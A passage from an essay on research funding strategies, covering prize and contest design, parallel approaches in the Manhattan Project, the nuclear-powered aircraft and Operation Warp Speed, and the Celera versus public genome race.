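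Gallini and Scotchmer also warn that a prize equal to the full value of the result works well only if a single firm can do the research. With several firms, the funder has to find the most efficient ones and get them to work at the right speed. An auction for the job can find the cheapest firm but may not make it hurry. An open prize can speed up the work but may attract less efficient firms. In theory, the best solution is to offer a menu of fixed payments and prizes, so that each firm's choice reveals how efficient it is.

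### Prizes and follow-on contracts

Buyers often need someone to produce an invention as well as someone to devise it. In 2016, for example, Transport for London issued a single tender to develop and produce a new conductor rail. The inventor may not be the cheapest producer, so rewarding an invention with the production contract seems wasteful. The buyer could instead pay the inventor a cash prize and give the contract to whoever can do the work most cheaply.

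In *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, Che, Iossa and Rey (2021) found that a buyer should reward an invention with a cash prize and give the production contract to the firm with the lowest costs only if it knows every firm's costs. If firms know their own costs and the buyer doesn't, whichever firm gets the contract will make some profit. Since the buyer has to give up that profit anyway, it should use it to reward good inventions, by favouring the inventor for the contract if the invention is valuable and putting the inventor at a disadvantage if it is not. A cash prize is then useful only when the invention is so valuable that the contract is not enough of a reward.

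Some governments already do something like this. When firms that had proposed airport projects bid for the contracts, for example, Chile gave them a bonus worth 20 percentage points of the allowed score for the first two projects and 10 for the third. Cash matters more when many firms could do the work at similar cost, because the contract then brings little profit. The model also assumes that the buyer can prove how valuable the invention is, which is easier for a train's energy use than for most research.

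### First to finish, or best by a deadline

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, distinguishes a race, won by the first entrant to meet a fixed standard, from a tournament, won by the best entry at a fixed date. Netflix started a race in 2006 when it offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. It could set a precise standard because it could test the contestants' algorithms on data hidden from them.

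A sponsor who runs a race pays nothing unless somebody meets the standard, but contestants have little reason to go beyond it. In a tournament, contestants keep trying to improve until the deadline, and the sponsor only has to decide which entry is best. Taylor argued that tournaments are useful when a sponsor can't observe how hard researchers work and a court couldn't verify what they achieved, conditions that often make an ordinary research contract unenforceable. But the sponsor has to pay the winner even if the best entry is useless.

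Taylor also found that a sponsor should limit entry, because each researcher makes less effort as the number of contestants grows. In the $1 million example, the sponsor could limit the contest to four teams directly or by charging an entry fee of about $40,000. This advice is less convincing if the sponsor doesn't know who has good ideas, since a limit might exclude the only team with a different approach. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, which covers 755 software contests, found that most contestants did worse with more rivals but the most skilled did better.

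Sponsors also have to decide whether to reward one winner or several. In the $1 million example, splitting the prize equally among all the successful teams would leave expected winnings unchanged, so eight teams would still enter. When contestants differ in skill, a single large prize may discourage those who think they can't win it. In an experiment in Freeman and Gelber's *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments* (2010), people solved more mazes for several prizes of different sizes than for one large prize. Che and colleagues, however, conclude that the buyer in their model should never split a cash prize between inventors. A sponsor who can use several solutions, like Scherer's drug company, has a stronger reason to pay for more than one.

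### Whether rivals see each other's progress

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) shows that a sponsor who needs only one solution can have a better chance of getting it by keeping successes secret and sharing the prize than by announcing any success immediately and giving the whole prize to the first team. Either change alone is no better, and often worse, because sharing makes success less rewarding and secrecy makes teams worry that someone has already won.

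To see why, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a problem is solvable. Two teams compete for $1 million over two rounds, and an attempt costs $90,000 per round. If the problem is solvable, each attempt has a 60 percent chance of success.

Suppose first that the sponsor announces every result and pays only the first team to succeed. If both teams fail in the first round, the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 14 percent. Even a team working alone in the second round could then expect to win only $83,000, so both teams give up.

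Now suppose the sponsor announces nothing until the end and divides the prize equally among the teams that succeed. After the first round, a team that has failed knows only about its own failure, so it thinks there is a 29 percent chance that the problem is solvable. If it is solvable, the rival will probably succeed too, so a success earns the team 58 percent of the prize on average. A second attempt therefore brings in $99,000 on average, and both teams keep going. The chance that at least one of them finds a solution rises from 42 percent to 49 percent.

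Keeping results secret would fail here unless the teams also shared the prize. A team would realise that it could win in the second round only if its rival had also failed in the first, and in that case the problem is probably unsolvable. Sharing the prize but making results public would fail too, because both teams would still give up after seeing each other's failures.

The secrecy helps only because the teams could fail for the same reason, so news of one team's failure would discourage the other. If their approaches had nothing in common, the sponsor should announce results and pay only the first to succeed. According to Halac and colleagues, sharing the prize and keeping results secret is best if a team would keep working even if it knew that every rival had already succeeded. If a team wouldn't keep working for half the prize, even knowing that the problem was solvable, the sponsor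 should use the public contest with one winner. Between these two cases, it may be best to stay silent until a certain number of teams have succeeded.

Secrecy can also waste effort, because a team may keep working on a problem that its rival has already solved. The sponsor in this model wants the highest chance of a solution and ignores what the teams spend. A sponsor who counted that spending could still prefer secrecy and sharing if the solution were worth much more than the largest prize it could offer.

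### Objections to prizes

Prize entrants must finance themselves, and in the example with eight teams, each loses its $100,000 about nine times out of ten. The sponsor can reduce their risk by paying part of the costs in advance. To attract four teams with a prize alone, it would have to offer about $680,000. If it chose four teams and paid half their costs, a prize of $340,000 would be enough. In both cases, the sponsor would expect to pay about $400,000 in total. But with advance payments, the sponsor would have to pick the teams, and a team could take the money and do very little. Gallini and Scotchmer note that grant agencies limit this problem by giving future grants to researchers whose earlier work succeeded.

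Rivals also hide partial results and dead ends. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, point out that a firm gains when its competitors work in the wrong direction. *Designing Dynamic Contests* explains that smaller awards along the way, such as those Netflix offered, encourage teams to reveal their progress to the sponsor, who can then choose whether to announce it. The sponsor can also make the winning result public. In 1839 the French government bought the patent on Daguerre's photographic process and let everyone use it, and many technical improvements followed. Neither method does much to reveal dead ends, because both reward teams for what worked.

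A sponsor who already has the solution may be tempted not to pay for it. Gallini and Scotchmer warn that sponsors can easily find reasons to withhold a prize, and teams that expect this won't enter. A clear test of success helps. The Wolfskehl prize, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, left little room for dispute. A tournament also helps, because the sponsor has promised to pay someone. For more complicated goals, the sponsor can sign a binding contract. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The vaccines had to meet a set standard and the countries had to want them, and four suppliers made offers on these terms.

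Contestants also work toward whatever the sponsor measures, which may not be what people need. In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical grounds the following year, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 of the winning model by 1997. Sales fell short, which many observers blamed on the high price, and Whirlpool never received the prize. The sales requirement wasn't enough to produce a popular refrigerator, but it kept the utilities from paying the prize for one that sold too few units.

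Adding technical requirements to a prize does not always improve it. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost under 25 cents and give immediate results that a health worker with a primary education and two hours' training could interpret. Nobody claimed the prize, and Thomas Kalil, who has written on prize policy, blamed the number of requirements. The purse may also have been too small, but it is hard to know whether a larger one would have succeeded.

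Addressing either of the last two objections can make the other worse. If a sponsor fixes precise rules in advance, it can't easily refuse to pay, but it may have to reward something useless. Keeping the right to judge the result lets the sponsor reject useless work, but contestants have to trust its judgement. Basing payment on sales or use leaves the decision to customers, which protects both sides if the result is a product that people can buy and judge for themselves.

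## Government programs that developed several approaches at once

A prize leaves the choice of approach to the entrants, but governments with an urgent need have sometimes picked several approaches themselves and paid for all of them. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Nelson used it to illustrate the argument for parallel strategies, but its managers did more than run several approaches and keep the best one.

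### Uranium, plutonium and two kinds of bomb

When a neutron hits a uranium atom, the atom can split, releasing energy and more neutrons that may split other atoms. A bomb needs material in which this chain reaction grows extremely fast. Uranium-235 is suitable, but it makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and more than 99 percent is uranium-238, which can't sustain such a reaction. The two are isotopes, forms of the same element that behave the same way chemically but differ in mass. Engineers therefore couldn't separate them by ordinary chemistry and had to exploit the difference in mass, which is only about 1 percent. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, describes four ways of doing this.

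In electromagnetic separation, a machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter atoms more, so the two streams land in separate collectors. The method achieves high purity but handles only tiny quantities. In 1940, a single instrument would have needed about 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, developed a much larger version called the calutron, and the project eventually used hundreds of them.

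Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium hexafluoride gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 move about 0.4 percent faster, so they get through slightly more often. Each pass enriches the gas so little that reaching 90 percent uranium-235 would take nearly 1,700 passes in a row, even with perfect barriers. The barrier needed millions of holes per square inch and had to survive a corrosive gas, and in 1942 nobody knew how to make one reliably.

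A centrifuge spins the same gas in a cylinder. The heavier molecules tend to move outward, so operators can draw gas richer in uranium-235 from near the centre. At first, many scientists thought this was the most promising method.

Liquid thermal diffusion uses two vertical pipes, one inside the other, with liquid uranium hexafluoride between them. Steam heats the inner pipe and water cools the outer one. The lighter isotope tends to gather near the hot wall, where the liquid rises, so the top of the column becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. The equipment is simple, but it can't make uranium pure enough for a bomb.

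Plutonium offered a way around the problem. Inside a nuclear reactor, some of the common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which also works in a bomb. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can separate it from uranium. But in early 1942 nobody had built a working reactor or produced a visible amount of plutonium. According to a history of the project cited in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), the two materials made a good pair because scientists knew uranium fairly well but found it hard to separate, while plutonium promised to be easy to separate but was almost unknown. The two approaches were therefore likely to run into different problems.

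A bomb also has to bring its material together before the chain reaction blows it apart. In the gun design, ordinary explosive fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the implosion design, explosives around a plutonium core squeeze it from all sides at once. Engineers had long experience with artillery to draw on for the gun, and scientists expected it to work with either material. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, directed by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, therefore gave the gun priority and had a small group work on implosion as a backup. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which Oppenheimer didn't expect to be ready during the war.

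### The decisions of 1942

In spring 1942, James Conant, a chemist who oversaw the research for the government, had to advise on which methods to develop. He wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime science office, that five methods looked equally promising but might differ by six months or a year in how long they took. Anyone who dropped two or three of them, he wrote, "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle dates this letter to both May 14 and April 14. May seems more likely, because the program's leaders met to settle the question on May 23.

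Sources also differ on what the methods were. Lenfle describes all five as ways of separating uranium, but Gosling lists only three separation methods under consideration that May, plus the reactor for making plutonium. Groueff (1965), in *Interview with Dr. James Conant*, suggests the fifth was a second kind of reactor, which used heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons. Scherer puts the expected cost of each method at about $100 million.

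Urgency and secrecy were also reasons for backing all the methods. Hershberg, in *Conant & the Bomb*, describes Conant's fear that German scientists could be as much as a year ahead and that even three months' delay might be fatal. Conant also told Bush that scientists whose methods lost out might complain publicly, which would have been disastrous for a secret program. He told Groueff that the committee had recommended an all-out effort only if the urgency justified it, which only the president could judge. Roosevelt approved the plan on June 17, after asking Bush whether there was enough money.

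The experts' favourite changed almost every year, which is the best evidence that Conant was right. The centrifuge received much of the early American funding for separating isotopes. In 1941 a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation, thermal diffusion and plutonium. In autumn 1942, the American committee considered putting all its money on the electromagnetic method, but Conant talked it out of doing so. A few weeks later, reviewers led by Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce a useful amount. By mid-1944 the British had given up on gaseous diffusion, which turned out to work.

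The committee overseeing the project cancelled the centrifuge on November 12, 1942. Conant had called it the "weakest horse" in October. Vibration kept breaking parts of the test model, and a full plant might have needed tens of thousands of machines.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work after the war with fairly minor changes and existing engineering techniques. Centrifuges proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too quickly and then only adjusted the details. Cancelling the centrifuge may still have been sensible for a program that needed a bomb by 1945. But the tests had shown only that one design failed, which is easy to mistake for the failure of a whole approach.

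At the same meeting, the committee decided to build full-scale plants for the electromagnetic, gaseous diffusion and plutonium methods without building pilot plants first. DuPont, the chemical company that took on the plutonium work, later built a pilot plant despite this decision. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who had taken charge of the project in September, wanted to save time and accepted that some money would be wasted.

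For smaller choices, the managers followed the cheaper pattern that RAND later recommended, which let them drop options without abandoning a factory. Engineers considered cooling the plutonium reactors with helium, water or liquid metal, and chose water in early 1943 after comparing the designs on paper. Physicists also tried alternatives to the calutron. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter XI. Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes* describes one of them, the isotron, which a Princeton group worked on until February 1943, when most of its members moved to other jobs.

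All the approaches shared one large uncertainty, which was how much material a bomb would need. In October 1942, Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was, and they answered that it was right to within a factor of ten. Groves later compared this to a caterer being told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. By the end of the year the estimate had roughly doubled, and in July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had indicated. A much higher figure could have put a wartime bomb out of reach whichever method the project used, and adding more methods would have helped only by increasing total output.

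### What the approaches cost

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives spending by site through the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time. The table combines some of the smaller items.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | 25% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion | $16 million | 1% |
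| Rest of Oak Ridge | Pilot reactor, headquarters and utilities | $183 million | 10% |
| Hanford | Plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | $74 million | 4% |
| Heavy-water plants | Supplies for an alternative reactor | $27 million | 1% |
| Materials, other research and overhead | Shared by the whole project | $210 million | 11% |
| Total | | $1,890 million | 100% |

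The three uranium plants together cost about two and a half times as much as Hanford. All the work at Los Alamos, including the gun, implosion and fusion research, cost less than a fifth as much as Hanford. The backup research on implosion was only part of that work, but without the design it produced, Hanford's plutonium would have been useless during the war.

Besides money, the project needed scarce labour and materials. Conant told Groueff that it could succeed only because Groves, after a tremendous struggle, won priority for them over other war work. Ord points out that good scientists were also scarce, and that extra money couldn't have produced many more of them before the war ended. A funder who adds another approach may therefore slow down the existing ones, even with a nearly unlimited budget.

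### The crisis of 1944

By spring 1944, none of the uranium methods had met its target. The first set of calutrons at Y-12 had leaked, broken down and finally shorted out because of rust and sediment in the cooling oil, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. Four sets didn't run together until April, four months late. K-25 still lacked a satisfactory barrier. A pilot plant might have revealed such faults earlier, although building one would have taken time too.

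Then the plutonium gun proved unworkable. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium made in a reactor and found that the atoms split spontaneously about five times as often as in earlier samples made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. In a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which is practically impossible to separate out. Stray neutrons from the plutonium-240 would start the chain reaction before the gun could bring the two pieces together, and the bomb would fizzle. Further measurements had confirmed the problem by July. The project would soon have plutonium but no bomb design that could use it, and there was too little uranium-235 for the gun design that still worked.

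Ord suggests that the managers might have abandoned plutonium if they had understood this earlier, because implosion looked so difficult. If so, the project was lucky to discover the problem only after it had built much of Hanford, and a funder can hardly plan for such luck.

Thermal diffusion also helped the uranium program. A government committee had decided in 1940 that the method wasn't worth pursuing, but the physicist Philip Abelson continued to develop it for the US Navy, which Roosevelt had kept out of the atomic bomb program. A review in early 1943 recommended expanding Abelson's work but not replacing gaseous diffusion with it. In 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using thermal diffusion as a first step, to enrich uranium slightly before it went to Y-12. Gosling dates Oppenheimer's letter to late April, while Lenfle places the suggestion in June.

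Slight enrichment helps because a calutron can process only a limited amount of uranium a day. If the uranium fed in is 1.4 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.7 percent, the same machine collects roughly twice as much uranium-235. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant called S-50 running, with 2,142 columns modelled on those in Abelson's plant. It could use steam from the nearly finished power station at K-25. S-50 began production in early 1945 and cost less than 1 percent of the whole project.

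The engineers fed Y-12 with uranium from S-50, and then with uranium from K-25 once that plant started up. By April 1945, K-25 was working well enough to confirm that the best order was S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. This order suited the three methods, because thermal diffusion at S-50 could slightly enrich large amounts of ordinary uranium, gaseous diffusion at K-25 could enrich it much further, and the calutrons at Y-12 could finish enriching small amounts of fairly rich material.

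At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. The uranium gun was nearly a routine engineering job by then, so many of the people working on it could move to implosion. Oppenheimer closed down work on the plutonium gun cautiously, in case the measurements were wrong. For a month, the laboratory had to keep enough staff and equipment to resume that work with no more than another month's delay.

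Implosion required research as well as engineering, because the explosion had to squeeze the core almost perfectly evenly, which nobody had ever done. According to *Experimenting in the Unknown* (Gillier and Lenfle, 2019), the scientists lacked theory, adequate instruments and an established organisation for such experiments. They often used several overlapping methods to study a single question. Oppenheimer's team settled the design at the end of February 1945, and Groves reluctantly approved a full test because so much was still uncertain. The test on July 16 succeeded. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki on August 9.

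### Combining, switching and adding

In economic models of parallel strategies, a funder usually starts with a fixed list of approaches and picks a winner. Lenfle argues that the Manhattan Project's managers succeeded partly because they changed the list and how the approaches on it related to each other. They combined uranium separation methods that had been competing, moved people from the gun bomb design to the implosion design, and added thermal diffusion late in the project. A funder who kept only the best separation method in summer 1944 would have missed the benefit of using three together.

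Gosling shows that the project began combining methods before the crisis of 1944. In late summer 1943, Groves decided that K-25 would stop at about 50 percent uranium-235, instead of enriching uranium fully, and send the product to Y-12. This allowed the engineers to leave out the most troublesome part of the plant. Lenfle describes the project as a pure competition between approaches until the crisis, but the crisis extended an existing plan to combine them.

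The chemists at Hanford also combined competing methods. They had considered two chemicals for extracting plutonium from uranium, lanthanum fluoride and bismuth phosphate, and DuPont chose bismuth phosphate. Work at the Oak Ridge pilot plant then showed that bismuth phosphate didn't work for a later step, concentrating the plutonium. Lanthanum fluoride did work for that step, so Hanford used bismuth phosphate for extraction and lanthanum fluoride for concentration. Researchers had studied lanthanum fluoride thoroughly before DuPont chose the alternative, which is presumably why they could bring it back so quickly.

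Engineers could combine the uranium plants because each took in uranium and enriched it further. The plants did not need a complete redesign, although Y-12 needed some changes to handle material from K-25. The gun and implosion designs could not be combined this way because part of one was no use in the other. A funder hoping to combine approaches in another field, including AI alignment, would first have to check whether one approach can use another's output.

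Lenfle also stresses that somebody had to understand all the approaches and have the power to move money and people between them. Groves and Oppenheimer could do this, with the full support of the president. Scientists at Los Alamos met weekly to discuss the laboratory's work, which helped them see how their own part fitted into the whole. Elsewhere, the project's secrecy made it harder to follow all the work. For example, Groves wasn't up to date on the Navy's thermal diffusion work when Oppenheimer wrote about it. A race between separate firms or a prize contest normally has nobody in this position until the end.

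It is unclear how much the parallel strategy raised the chance of success. Uranium and plutonium each yielded a bomb by August 1945, so in hindsight either might have been enough. But in summer 1944 each was close to failing for a different reason, and a program that had backed only one would have had no alternative. Among the uranium methods, the benefit came mainly from using several plants together, which is more like adding capacity than insuring against failure. The simple formula for the chance that at least one approach works doesn't measure that benefit.

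### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The United States also ran parallel approaches in a program that failed. In 1946 the Air Force began studying nuclear-powered aircraft, which could in principle stay in the air for days without refuelling. From the early 1950s, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear energy, paid for two reactor designs. General Electric developed a direct cycle, in which air passes through the reactor, heats up and drives a jet engine. Pratt & Whitney worked on an indirect cycle, in which a liquid carries heat from the reactor to the engine. The direct cycle was simpler but could release radioactive material in its exhaust. The indirect cycle was expected to allow a smaller reactor, but it needed pumps and heat exchangers that could contain extremely hot, corrosive liquid.

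Both designs made progress on the ground. Oak Ridge ran a small reactor for the indirect approach in 1954, and General Electric ran a jet engine on reactor heat in Idaho in 1956. A converted bomber flew 47 times with a working reactor on board to test radiation shielding, but ordinary engines powered it. President Kennedy cancelled the program in March 1961, after about 15 years and $1 billion. He told Congress that the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft was still very remote.

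Backing two designs protected the program if one way of moving heat from a reactor to an engine failed, but the larger problems affected both designs. A reactor needs heavy shielding to protect the crew, and an aircraft has to be light. A crash of either aircraft could contaminate the surrounding land. The military need was also shrinking, because conventional bombers could refuel in flight and long-range missiles could reach the same targets. Even if either company had solved all its engineering problems, the Air Force might not have wanted the aircraft.

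The tests could also give a misleading impression of progress. Running a jet engine on a test stand showed that a reactor could supply the heat, but not that an aircraft could carry the reactor and its shielding and still perform well enough to be useful. The military also changed its mind several times about what kind of aircraft it wanted, which made it harder to judge either design. The government might have done better to study the shielding and the military need more thoroughly before paying for two sets of engines, because those questions affected whether it should have a program at all.

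### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a program to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. It supported six main candidates, two for each of three general vaccine technologies, called platforms. Messenger RNA vaccines give cells temporary instructions for making a viral protein. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a harmless virus that can't reproduce. Protein vaccines contain the viral protein itself and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

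| Developer | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Messenger RNA | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | US authorisation in February 2021; restrictions from 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford University | Viral vector | No US authorisation, but wide use in other countries |
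| Novavax | Protein | US authorisation in July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Delay after a weak immune response in older adults; European approval in 2022, but no US authorisation |

The pandemic suited a parallel strategy much better than the nuclear aircraft did. It was costing far more each month than any single vaccine candidate, so saving time was worth a lot. There was also a good way to choose between candidates, because the companies ran randomised trials with tens of thousands of people, comparing how many became ill with and without the vaccine. The government paid for factories and doses before the results were in, knowing that some of the money might be wasted. It was also useful to have more than one successful vaccine, because supplies were short at first and the vaccines differed in storage and number of doses.

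Having two candidates on each platform guarded against problems with any one product. The German company CureVac developed a third messenger RNA vaccine outside the program, and it was only 48 percent effective in its main trial, compared with about 95 percent for Pfizer's and Moderna's. If the government had backed only one messenger RNA candidate and chosen a poor one, it might have blamed the platform, much as the Manhattan Project's managers gave up on the centrifuge after one design failed.

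The six candidates used several platforms, but all of them trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein. If an immune response to the spike had not protected people, or had made the disease worse, all six would probably have failed. Adding a seventh vaccine with the same target wouldn't have reduced this risk. It may well have been a sensible risk to take, because earlier research on related coronaviruses gave good reason to choose the spike.

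The program's contribution is hard to measure. Pfizer turned down federal money for development and ran its own trials, but it accepted an order worth nearly $2 billion for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer might well have finished at about the same time without the order. Moderna, a smaller company that had never brought a product to market, relied much more on government help. The program's effect therefore differs for each vaccine, and the fact that several worked doesn't show how many would have existed without it.

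### What famous successes can show

A list of famous successes can make a strategy look better than it is. Suppose 100 governments attempt difficult programs. Eighty use a parallel strategy, and 16 of them succeed. The other 20 use a sequential strategy, and 8 succeed. A historian who studied only the successes would find that two-thirds used a parallel strategy and might recommend it, even though the parallel programs succeeded at half the rate of the sequential ones.

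Adding the failures wouldn't settle the matter either. Governments are more likely to back several approaches when a problem is hard and no approach looks good. The parallel programs in the example might have failed more often for that reason, and might have done worse with a sequential strategy. A researcher would need to compare programs that were about equally difficult at the start, but it is hard to judge that difficulty once everyone knows how the programs ended.

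The evidence is much weaker than that. Scherer found no systematic data on how widely parallel strategies are used. Some of the best-known examples, such as the 1,600 materials that Thomas Edison is said to have tested for lamp filaments and the 81 compounds that DuPont made on the way to nylon, come from successful projects. A company that tested 81 compounds and found nothing would have had little reason to publicise it. The nuclear aircraft is unusually well documented for a failure because it was a very large public program. Smaller failures leave fewer records.

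Large programs can also succeed without developing several approaches at once. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2014), in *Using design theory to characterize various forms of breakthrough R&D projects*, compared the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the US Navy's program for submarine-launched missiles. The Manhattan managers explored different solutions at the same time, while the Polaris managers concentrated on controlling the design process. The choice between these methods seems to depend on what is unknown at the start.

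Ord treats the wartime atomic weapons work of the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan as something of a natural experiment. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, probably because their samples were impure, and concluded that it wouldn't work in a reactor. They then depended on heavy water, which came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. British scientists made the same mistake, but the Americans later told them about it. Soviet scientists measured graphite correctly but considered only reactors with fuel spread evenly through the graphite, and wrongly concluded that they would need enriched uranium. In each case, one mistaken result closed off a good approach for years.

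These cases support continuing a second approach and repeating an important test before dropping an approach. Comparing the countries doesn't show how much the American parallel strategy mattered, because the United States also had far more money, more scientists and no fighting on its mainland, and the strategy was partly a result of these advantages. At its peak, the American project employed about 125,000 people, while the Soviet program had about 20 scientists in 1943.

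Histories of individual programs are more useful for showing how a strategy works than how often it succeeds. The Manhattan Project's records show that able experts repeatedly misjudged which separation method was best, and that a rejected method became useful once someone thought of a different job for it. Those findings hold regardless of how many other programs failed, but estimating how much a parallel strategy raises the chance of success would require data on failed programs that nobody has collected.

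## The race to sequence the human genome, and what races do to quality

The managers of the Manhattan Project chose its approaches and could combine them when one ran into trouble, but nobody had that power over the two teams that raced to sequence the human genome in the late 1990s. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, was already under way when a new company, Celera, announced that it would finish sooner with a different approach. Both published drafts in the same week of February 2001, and scientists could later check them against a nearly finished sequence.

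### Two ways to assemble a genome

The human genome is about 3 billion bases long. Bases are the chemical units of DNA and come in four kinds. Sequencing means finding their order. The machines of the 1990s could read only a few hundred bases at a time, so scientists had to break DNA into pieces, read the pieces and use a computer to fit them together by looking for overlaps. If the end of one read matches the beginning of another, the two probably come from neighbouring places in the genome.

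Repeated sequences make this much harder. Suppose a stretch of 6,000 bases, R, occurs twice in the genome, once between A and B and once between C and D. Reads of 500 bases can show that A leads into R, and that R leads into both B and D, but not whether A belongs with B or with D. A wrong guess joins two distant parts of the genome. The computer may also merge the two copies of R into one. Repeats make up roughly half of the human genome, and some occur hundreds of thousands of times.

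The public project reduced this problem with clone-by-clone sequencing, which keeps track of where each piece came from. As *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* explains, scientists broke the genome into fragments of about 150,000 bases and copied them in bacteria. They then cut each fragment with an enzyme and mapped the fragments by comparing the lengths of the resulting pieces, because fragments that share many lengths probably overlap. They chose about 33,000 of the 354,000 mapped fragments to sequence, broke each into small pieces, and read and assembled each fragment separately. A copy of R elsewhere in the genome caused no confusion during this assembly, because the computer was working on only 150,000 bases at a time. But making the map and handling thousands of fragments was slow.

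Celera used whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which works without first mapping the genome. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, 2004) describes how the company broke the genome at random into fragments of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases and read both ends of each. This produced 27 million reads, which covered the genome about five times, and Celera assembled them all with one program.

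Celera used paired ends to handle repeats. If one end of a 10,000-base fragment lies in A and the other in B, then A and B must be about 10,000 bases apart. The computer can therefore connect A to B across R without determining which copy of R each read came from. Many scientists doubted that this would work on a genome as large and repetitive as the human one.

### From Celera's announcement to the finished sequence

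The public project began in 1990 as a 15-year effort, according to *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, and its laboratories had agreed to release new data daily. In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a company, Celera, would sequence the genome within three years, four years before the public project was due to finish. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* describes Celera's plan to build a commercial database and release data to the public every three months. Venter replied to critics that quarterly was "a lot closer to nightly than it is to never".

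The public project asked for more money and made a rough draft its first priority. In autumn 1998 its leaders moved the target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and promised a draft by 2001. The following March they moved the draft deadline up to spring 2000. Meanwhile, Celera tested its approach on the fruit fly, whose genome it published with a public team in 2000.

In April 2000 Venter told Congress that Celera had finished sequencing the human genome, though it still had to assemble the pieces. *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000), a report from a conference, said the public project had 85 percent of the genome in draft by May. Wade's *The Meaning of the Life Script* says the public project had not tried to assemble its pieces by computer because it expected its map to be enough. Jim Kent, a graduate student in California, wrote an assembly program in about a month and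 produced a first assembly only days before the two teams' joint appearance at the White House on June 26, where Celera announced a first assembly and the public project announced a rough draft.

The papers followed in February 2001. Weitzman reports in *The Human Genome Consortium paper* that the public draft, the work of 20 groups, covered 94 percent of the genome. In April 2003 the public project announced that its sequence was complete, although several hundred gaps remained.

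The usual cost estimates are about $3 billion for the public project and $300 million for Celera, but they are a poor guide to which approach was cheaper. The public figure covers 13 years of work, including maps, better sequencing methods and the genomes of other organisms, and Celera used the public data for free.

### Whether Celera's sequence was independent

Sulston (2002) recalls in *The Common Thread* that the public project's leaders had waited almost three years to see if Celera could do what it promised. *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (Venter, Adams and colleagues, 2001), Celera's paper, didn't settle the matter, because Celera had cut the public sequence into pieces of 550 bases and assembled them together with its own reads.

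In 2002 three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued that this made the paper a poor test of Celera's approach. Their objection, as summarised in The Scientist, was that the pieces Celera cut from the public sequence overlapped too evenly. Pieces that fall at random and cover a genome twice on average miss about 14 percent of it (e⁻²). Celera's pieces started at regular intervals and left almost no gaps, so the computer might have just put the public sequence back together. Waterston and colleagues simulated this by cutting up the sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way, and it reassembled well.

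Myers, Sutton and colleagues (2002), in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, replied for Celera that chromosome 22 was too easy a test. It makes up only 1 percent of the genome, and its sequence was already finished, so a program could require perfect overlaps. Most of the public data was rough, so Celera's program had to accept overlaps that matched by only 94 percent, which makes similar repeats easier to confuse. Myers and colleagues repeated the simulation under more realistic conditions.

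| Public data cut into pieces | Match required | Number of assembled stretches | Half of all bases are in stretches at least this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22 alone | 100% | 781 | 2,488,500 bases |
| Chromosome 22 alone | 94% | 2,433 | 256,000 bases |
| Chromosome 22, assembled along with the rest of the genome | 94% | 10,142 | 20,400 bases |
| Whole genome | 94% | 2,081,677 | 6,800 bases |

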